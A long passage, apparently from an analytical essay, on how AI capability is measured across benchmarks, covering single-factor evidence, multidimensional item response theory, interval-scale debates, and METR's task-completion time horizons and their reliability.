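The hard test's difficulty on the common scale then depends on which model links it to the middle test. It is 4 with the balanced model, 2 with the problem-solver and 6 with the reader. If only one of these models were available, the error could not be detected from the scores.

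Defenders of a common scale can reply that real models seldom differ this much in their strengths and weaknesses. Models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, so a single factor accounts for most of the variation between them.

### How much one factor explains

The first principal component of a set of benchmark scores is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. The usual figure for human intelligence tests is 40% to 60%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a related method, and found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The last two results are not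 independent, because both use data from the company Artificial Analysis.

The common factor may be so strong because language models all start by learning to predict internet text. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that this shared objective outweighs later training. The choice of tests also matters. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* itself attributes the 75% partly to a shortcoming of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

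A large first component may also just reflect a wide range of models. In the example with code and image specialties, the first component would capture 95% of the variation among models of very different ages and 60% within one generation. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which inflates the correlations. When he divided the models by period, the first component captured 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from the period when reasoning models arrived. That drop is very weak evidence, because with four models and four benchmarks, completely unrelated scores would give a first component of about 60% on average.

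Zhu tested the same idea on more models by removing each benchmark's trend over time. The first factor then explained 59.6% of the benchmarks' shared variation, down from 74.5%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so there may have been no drop. Even after this adjustment, no second factor stood out from what random data would produce.

Prediction is a more sensitive test. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically significant with the linear methods that predicted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees.

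In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in individual answers. They tested 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks and compared describing each model by a single ability with describing it by a general ability plus three others. Using several abilities better predicted a model's results on tasks it had not yet taken, but the two approaches differed much less on new items from tasks it had already taken.

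None of these analyses covers the range from the weakest models on the scale to research mathematics and long software tasks. Krumdick and colleagues come closest. They include models from half a billion parameters up to large commercial ones, but their main analysis leaves out reasoning models. The gap is hard to fill because a benchmark on which every weak model scores zero can't show how those models' abilities correlate.

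Krakauer reports a correlation of 0.42 between WinoGrande, an easy commonsense benchmark, and MATH, a harder benchmark of competition mathematics. This was the lowest of 28 pairwise correlations, which averaged 0.82. A low correlation would be expected if the lower and upper parts of the scale measured different abilities. But this one may rest on as few as five models, and WinoGrande's ceiling could also have lowered it. The evidence for a single factor is therefore much stronger for neighboring parts of the scale than for the whole scale.

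### Models that one number describes badly

Ho and colleagues checked how well their single scale reproduced the scores on each benchmark. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures are slightly inflated because they fitted the scale to the same scores.

The prediction errors differed by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, Ho and colleagues predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text and images.

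Greg Burnham looked for such patterns in nearly the same data in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The first component explained about half of the variation, and all the benchmarks he lists for it had positive weights. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for video, visual physics and the hardest part of FrontierMath. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

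Burnham describes two possible explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, developers must work on each ability separately, but the abilities rise together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

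In a deep world, a model's ability estimate should predict its performance on a new kind of task. In a contingent world, it does so only while developers keep improving all the abilities together, and a developer that concentrated on one domain could break the pattern. Burnham used only benchmarks created since 2023, so his analysis doesn't cover the old, easy tests at the low end.

A second dimension is clearer when the benchmarks measure behavior as well as skill. *BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, September 2026) analyzed the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six that test reasoning and ten from a safety suite. The analysis used no information about which benchmarks belonged to which group, but it found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, and every repeat of the analysis found the same two.

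Several benchmarks did not fit their labels. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, depended more on reasoning than on safety, so a low score may partly mean that a model misunderstood the questions. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, and Ai2 scored models higher for refusing or failing to provide it, so models with better reasoning tended to score lower. A single scale that treated a high WMDP score as a sign of ability would count this knowledge against these models. Ai2 reports no further split within the six reasoning benchmarks, which gives some support for using one reasoning scale.

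Differences between models can also come from the way a test presents its questions. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* places 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard on a two-dimensional map. It extends the Rasch curve with a penalty for the distance between a model and an item:

logit of P = θ − b − distance

A model is more likely to solve items close to it on the map than equally difficult items farther away. In several tasks, items with the same correct answer grouped together. On one yes-or-no task, one model got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, and another model did the reverse. A single reasoning ability can't explain these results. Each model seems to favor one answer regardless of the question.

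The paper also compares variants of Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 whose totals differ by only 14 right answers. On 2,158 items, or 37%, one model was right and the other wrong. That disagreement alone isn't strong evidence of different abilities. Two equally able models with a 56% chance of answering each item correctly would disagree on about 49% of the items by chance, or somewhat fewer if the items varied in difficulty.

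The stronger evidence comes from the answer preferences. When the paper removed their estimated effect from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The typical model moved 61 places. But the new order is not clearly better. In a separate check on 17 models, a similar correction made the ranking agree less with one based on the full text of the answers (rank correlation 0.88 instead of 0.98).

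### What several abilities offer and cost

Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities and each item a weight for each of them. With two abilities, the curve becomes:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b)))

The weights k₁ and k₂ set how much each ability counts on the item. The response curve becomes a surface because the chance of success now depends on two abilities (Ackerman, 2003). In this version, a high value of one ability can make up for a low value of the other. That is reasonable for a problem with two routes to the answer, but less so for one that requires a model to read a diagram and then write code, because a model that fails either step fails the task.

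A profile of several abilities can show that a model is strong in code and weak in vision, and can also explain some of the differential item functioning between model families.

The greatest cost is the amount of data required. The next table applies the method to the data in Ho and colleagues' main analysis.

| Abilities per model | Values to estimate | Scores per value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 5.2 |
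| 2 | 466 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 677 | 2.0 |

Floor and ceiling effects worsen the shortage of informative scores, because each ability needs its own. If a weak model scores between 20% and 80% on reading tests and zero on every mathematics test, the results give a good estimate of its reading ability but only an upper limit on its mathematical ability. A single scale hides this gap by using the reading scores to estimate both.

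The axes are also arbitrary. Suppose a model has abilities of 2 and 0, and an item has weights of 1 and 0, so the weighted sum is 2. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees changes the abilities to 1.41 and 1.41 and the weights to 0.71 and 0.71, but the sum is still 2. Every prediction stays the same, so we can't tell from the answers which axes are real. Axes can also change direction between runs, and in one of Ai2's analyses, a lower value on the safety axis meant a safer model.

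Analysts can fix the axes by deciding in advance which items measure which ability, but the data may not support their choice. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found that one dimension was not enough to describe the results on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, but could not identify what the additional dimensions measured.

Finally, measuring several abilities does not always give a single ranking. If one model is ahead of another on every ability, and no item has a negative weight, it is more likely to answer correctly on every item whose discrimination and difficulty are the same for both models. Otherwise the order depends on how much each ability counts, which depends on the model's intended use.

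### When a separate scale is better

A simpler option is to make a separate scale for each domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from its scores in that domain alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but worse than that typical model on other benchmarks.

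Separate scales matter most for specialized models, which Epoch AI warns may get a low general score despite being very capable in their own domain. Separate scales also matter for decisions about a particular risk. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to make the cybersecurity scale. That scale is therefore a better guide than the general one to whether a model could help with cyberattacks.

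A domain scale has fewer scores behind each estimate. For a question about one domain, it is still better than the general scale if its standard error is smaller than the combined error of using the general score. Suppose models' abilities in the domain typically differ from their general ability by 5 ECI points, and the general score has a standard error of 2. The combined error is √(5² + 2²), or 5.4 points, so the domain score is better if its standard error is 4 but not if it is 8. Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a domain, which excludes models at the floor or ceiling of nearly everything in it.

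Epoch AI's domain scales can't show which domain is improving faster. Each scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at the same scores as the general index, so the mathematics and software scales would both show a 20-point rise between these models even if one skill had improved twice as much as the other. The scales can show sudden jumps, or a family of models moving ahead in one domain.

A scale limited to one domain can still measure different abilities at different points. A mathematics scale that runs from the school problems of GSM8K to the research problems of FrontierMath covers an even wider range than a school's mathematics scale. Evaluators can check each link between tests by estimating the harder test's difficulty separately from bridging models with different strengths, such as calculation and proofs, and seeing whether the estimates agree.

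## What a distance on the scale means

Even if a single ability accounts for all the answers, measuring the distance between two models takes more than ranking them. People draw three kinds of conclusion from an ability scale:

1. Model A is more able than model B.
2. The gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D.
3. Progress has sped up.

An ordinal scale, such as places in a race, shows only order. The runner-up may have finished a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Showing that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, because it means comparing gains from different periods. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as with time or weight.

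### Equal steps that become unequal

If the Rasch curve holds, the models' answers settle their order but not the size of the steps between them. To see why, replace every ability θ with A = exp(θ) and every difficulty b with B = exp(b). The curve becomes:

P = A / (A + B)

The table shows four models on both scales, and their chance of solving an item with b = 1 (B = 2.7).

| Model | θ | exp(θ) | Chance of success on either scale |
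|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| B | 1 | 2.7 | 50% |
| C | 2 | 7.4 | 73% |
| D | 3 | 20.1 | 88% |

If these models came out a year apart, progress would be a steady one unit a year on the first scale, but 1.7, 4.7 and then 12.7 units on the second. Both scales give the same predictions for every item, so no set of answers could show which description of progress is right.

Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that the exponential scale is the Bradley-Terry scale, from which chess ratings derive. Doubling a player's strength on this scale doubles the player's odds of beating any given opponent.

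Stretching part of a scale can remove an acceleration. In Epoch AI's September analysis, the frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year with them. If we multiply all distances below the changeover by 14/6, the rise becomes a steady 14 points a year. The order of the models and the predicted scores stay the same, but the response curves no longer share one simple shape, because the curve for each benchmark that spans the changeover now bends there. The simpler curves are a reason to prefer the original scale, though both scales fit the data equally well.

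Some comparisons hold on every scale that keeps the same order. If C and D both lie between A and B, the gap from A to B is larger than the gap from C to D. Likewise, if one developer takes two years to get from one level of ability to another and a rival covers the same range in one year, the rival was faster over that range.

### The dispute over the logit

Supporters of the Rasch curve argue that the logit is an equal unit because items can serve as a ruler. Suppose model A has a 27% chance of answering an item of difficulty 1 correctly, and model B has the same chance on an item of difficulty 2. The difference in ability between A and B then exactly offsets the difference in difficulty between the items. If model C has a 73% chance on the easier item and model D has the same chance on the harder one, the difference in ability between C and D offsets that same difference in difficulty.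 This suggests that the two differences in ability are equal.

Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed this kind of comparison into a theory, additive conjoint measurement, in 1964. Richard Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer applied it to the Rasch curve in 1979. The argument is stronger than an appeal to convention because it can be tested against the answers. If the pair of items matched the step from A to B but not the step from C to D, the Rasch curve would be wrong.

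But the comparison shows equal differences only if we have chosen to combine ability and difficulty by subtraction. On the exponential scale we combine them by division, and the same comparison shows equal ratios. B is 2.7 times A and D is 2.7 times C, while the differences are 1.7 and 12.7.

The argument also requires the items to have equal discrimination. If the harder item had a discrimination of 2, B's chance on it would fall to 12% and D's would rise to 88%, so the pair would match neither step. As Lewis points out, the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each benchmark its own slope, so this argument doesn't justify its unit.

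Floor and ceiling effects also make it hard to compare steps far apart on the scale. Two models with abilities of 10 and 11 would solve both items more than 99.9% of the time, so we could not check whether the pair of items matches the step between the models. To compare a step among weak models with one among strong models, we have to link them through a chain of intermediate items and models, or assume the curve has the right shape.

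Wendy Yen (1986), in *The Choice of Scale for Educational Measurement*, compared item response theory with Thurstone's older method and called for clearer criteria for choosing between scales. Lewis notes that the method of vertical scaling can compress or stretch the scale, so that children's development seems to slow down or speed up as they move through school.

The psychologist Joel Michell has a more basic objection, that psychologists assume abilities are quantities without testing the assumption. He also points out a paradox. If every item had a perfectly sharp threshold, so that all models above it succeeded and all models below it failed, the answers would show the order of the models but not the distances between them. The distances on a Rasch scale therefore come from the imperfect way that items separate test-takers.

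Lewis suggests, as a possible answer, that a sharp threshold may not measure ability better. A smooth curve reveals more about ability, as long as the smoothness reflects ability and not noise. This condition is doubtful for AI models. They often repeat their answers exactly, so much of the smoothness comes from differences between items that the difficulty estimate doesn't capture. The same two models would be more logits apart on a benchmark with more uniform items, because its curve would be steeper.

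Derek Briggs, in *Measuring Growth With Vertical Scales* (2013), argues that measuring students' growth on a vertical scale requires evidence that it is an interval scale, and he proposes testing this with the conditions of conjoint measurement. In the same year, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that without such evidence, conclusions about growth can depend on the choice of scale. Plausible order-preserving transformations of reading scores from the first years of American schooling reversed the growth of the gap between Black and white children in one of their two data sets and greatly reduced it in the other.

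### Lewis's argument about AI capability

Lewis argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis, meaning no interval scale on which each additional unit is the same amount of improvement. Inferring capability from a test result takes two steps, first from the result to what the test measures, then from that to what people care about. Both relationships can be approximate and still support a claim about order. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. But no one would conclude that the first person is 50% better, because that would require both relationships to be close to exact laws.

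Conjoint measurement addresses only the first step. Lewis argues that even a perfect Rasch scale would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and that capability could be almost any increasing function of those odds. A method called Mokken scaling drops the assumption that all response curves have the same shape, which makes the fit more flexible but the scale only ordinal.

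He also argues that the benchmarks and the models are not independent, because people write benchmarks to separate current and near-future models. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, the main strengths of reasoning models. In Lewis's refit of Epoch AI's data, benchmarks from 2024 onward had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. The 2024 acceleration might therefore come partly from a change in what the index measures.

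The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. All three metrics on which Epoch AI found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, as Lewis's explanation would predict. WeirdML showed none, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change. Lewis acknowledges that the fit may have handled the steeper slopes correctly, in which case the acceleration is real. Older benchmarks might also have shallow slopes only because most models in the data score at the benchmarks' ceilings.

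One reply is that temperature faced the same objections. A reader commenting on Lewis's post points out that thermometers based on different physical effects agree exactly only at the points where their makers calibrated them to agree. Even with the Kelvin scale, one could argue that the step from 10 to 100 kelvins is as large as the step from 100 to 1,000. Lewis describes how physicists arrived at a trustworthy scale by improving theory and thermometers together. He thinks AI measurement might develop the same way, but notes that it has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water.

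A scale can also be useful for forecasting without being a true interval scale. Different scales give the same predictions for existing scores but different forecasts of future ones, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. The steady trend in the index predicted 161 for June 2026, close to Claude Fable 5's 162.5. A straight line on the exponential scale, starting from GPT-5 at the same pace, would have given about 159. This result slightly favors the usual scale, but ten months is too short to decide between them.

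Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad alternative, because people already care about revenue and unemployment and need no theory of capability to interpret them. But these measures also have problems. Another comment on the post notes that, if current trends continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

### An S-curve or a straight line

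The assumed response curve also affects distances. Ho and colleagues tried replacing their S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. According to Lewis, the line fitted their data as well as the S-curve (R² of 0.868 versus 0.864). But the two shapes give very different distances for scores near 0% and 100%. The next table assumes that both have a slope of 25 percentage points per unit in the middle.

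| Rise in score | Rise in ability, S-curve | Rise in ability, clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 89% to 99% | 2.50 | 0.40 |

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by 10 points a year for four years, from 50% to 90%. On the clipped line, ability grows by 0.40 units every year. On the S-curve, the yearly gains are 0.41, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.81, so progress seems to accelerate.

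The clipped line gives every model at least 2 units above the benchmark the same expected score, 100%. On the S-curve, the expected score keeps rising with ability but never quite reaches 100%, so a score of 99% instead of 98% is still weak evidence of higher ability.

The similar R² values don't show that the choice is harmless, because least squares gives scores near the ends little influence. R² therefore mostly reflects the middle of the curve, where the two shapes agree. The comparison also used the older fitting method. The shape of the ends matters more in the revision by Álvarez and Barry, which gives extreme scores more influence.

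The ends of the curve can, in principle, be tested. Lewis explains that chess officials replaced a curve based on the normal distribution with the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted. A similar test for AI benchmarks would require many models that score near the floor or ceiling of one benchmark and whose abilities are well known from others. Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters little for the broad picture and more for small gaps, such as the one between two versions of the same model. A model's score on the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with its rank, so a chart of the ranks alone would look similar.

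### Human working time as a unit

METR gives its scale a readable unit by using something outside the test, the time people need for each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time of tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the fitted curve is:

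P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the two-parameter curve with log₂ h as ability, log₂ t as difficulty and β as slope. In METR's main method, each model has its own slope. A model with a 2-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a 65% chance of success on 1-hour tasks and a 35% chance on 4-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is 24 minutes.

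The anchor helps at the floor and ceiling. An ordinary calibration can't give a finite difficulty to a task that every model fails, but METR can time people on the task and place it on the scale before any model solves it.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors attempt most of them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Models usually make six attempts at each task. A 2-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and models are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do any 2-hour piece of office work, because the contractors lack a regular employee's background knowledge and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

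Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate at the horizon is therefore mostly an average over tasks that are easy for it and tasks that are hard.

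Capability isn't necessarily a ratio scale just because time is. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 293 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon in minutes, this update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the step is 1.3. A horizon that doubles every four months accelerates in hours but rises at a constant rate in doublings, so anchoring the scale to time doesn't settle whether progress is speeding up.

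Lewis argues that doublings are the more sensible unit because human working time grows exponentially with difficulty. People differ in speed by multiples, and a task slightly beyond someone's ability can take them many times as long. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors on tasks from METR's codebase. On this view, the exponential curve reflects how people slow down on hard tasks as much as how AI improves.

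He also shows that, with METR's curve, succeeding at more tasks can lower a model's horizon. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes would lower its horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, and the steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This problem affects the ranking of models as well as the distances between them. It largely disappears if all models share one slope, because an extra success then raises a model's estimated ability.

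### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether difficulty for AI really rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They used METR's data on 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks, and 26 models. They considered four statistical models:

- METR's original method fits a separate logistic curve, with its own slope, to each AI model.
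- A later version, which METR had also tried, gives all AI models the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian used it as their baseline because it predicted better than the original on 11 of 12 measures.
- Their first new version replaces the straight line with a flexible rising curve, called a spline, that converts human time into difficulty. All the AI models share this curve.
- Their second new version also estimates a separate difficulty for each task. It allows for the similarity of tasks in one family, and for repeated attempts by one AI model at one task tending to have the same result.

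Repeated attempts were far from independent. Under the baseline, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Ten attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian judged the four by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Both new versions did better than the baseline on all 12 measures, though the differences for most individual AI models were too small to be certain. The conversion curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. If horizons double every four months, METR's chart would show each rise as about 13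 months of progress.

The flat stretch doesn't depend on Nguyen and Fithian's choice to measure difficulty in logits, which may not be equal units either. It means that an AI model's chance of success is nearly the same on a 3-minute task as on a 30-minute one, and relabeling the scale doesn't change those chances. The two new versions gave substantially different horizons for six models between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

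METR's horizons may measure ability better than they measure time. After Nguyen and Fithian shifted and rescaled the ability estimates from their second version to fit METR's scale, the estimates matched METR's logarithmic horizons almost perfectly (R² 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from the same version did. The flat part of the conversion curve affects few tasks, while each ability estimate uses all of them, so assuming a straight line does little harm to the ability estimates. METR's chart is therefore close to an ordinary Rasch scale with its axis labelled in hours. Its exponential trend remains, but the hours are least reliable where the conversion curve bends.

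### How reliable the human times are

According to Nguyen and Fithian, the contractors' results were missing or unusable for 29% of the 228 tasks, so METR used an expert's estimate of the time for those. The measured times are rough too, because each task typically had about four human attempts.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human completion times when estimating the horizons and their growth, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's averages also leave out people who failed, many of whom would have needed longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

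The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and the check could not test for one. Suppose METR's contractors were average on 4-minute tasks but twice as fast as average on 8-hour tasks. An average contractor would then need 16 hours for the 8-hour tasks, so the rise from 4-minute tasks would span 7.9 doublings instead of 6.9. The true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than the reported one.

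### The ceiling returns in hours

A time scale has no upper limit, but the available tasks limit how precisely it can measure strong models. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks.

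The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. It extends much further above the estimate than below it, as is usual near a ceiling. The lower limit is less than half the estimate, and the upper limit is 5.5 times it. Cotra notes that long tasks are also more likely to have guessed human times. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

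In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR judged it roughly in line with the existing trend, though it relied partly on additional information from Anthropic.

METR's November update (by Kinniment and colleagues) extends the scale with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

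The longer tasks raise the ceiling, but their place on the scale depends on estimates of how long they take humans. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that longer tasks might not follow the same straight line, and that the conversion curve could become flat or steep again. If it is flat between 20 and 100 hours, a small gain in ability would raise the horizon fivefold.

The open-ended tasks also suggest that hours do not measure all kinds of work equally well. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues also fit an index called MCI, so the update does not rely on time horizons alone.

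### Converting the index into hours

If the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon measure the same ability, converting between them could make the index's units easier to interpret. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between a model's ability on their scale and the logarithm of its time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. This logarithmic relationship also explains how the index can rise steadily while the time horizon rises exponentially. As a comment on Lewis's post argues, the two can express the same progress in different units.

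The agreement is good evidence that the two measures rank models similarly, even though one combines dozens of benchmarks and the other uses METR's own tasks. It is weaker evidence that either scale has equal units. Both apply a logistic curve to test results, so the curve could distort both in the same way. Lewis suggests that they may also share an artefact around 2024. METR's set combines very short tasks with longer ones that seem to separate models more sharply. The strongest models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time newer, steeper benchmarks entered the index.

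Two measures that both rise over time will correlate strongly even if they have little else in common. Suppose release date explains 92% of the variation in each measure, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other. The R² between them would still be 0.85. A more demanding test would check whether models ahead of the trend on the index are also ahead of the trend on the time horizon.

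The conversion is also imprecise for individual models. If the horizons in the data have a standard deviation of 3 doublings, an R² of 0.85 leaves a typical error of 1.2 doublings. A predicted horizon of 10 hours would then have a 95% range of about 2 to 50 hours, and error in the line itself would widen that range. For the strongest models, the conversion extends the line beyond the horizons that METR could measure reliably.

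Converted horizons can also differ widely from results on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that others derived from the index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference probably reflects the tasks, since internal research work is less clearly specified and harder to score than METR's tests. An hour on the converted scale therefore refers to work like METR's tasks and can't be read as an hour of a researcher's job.
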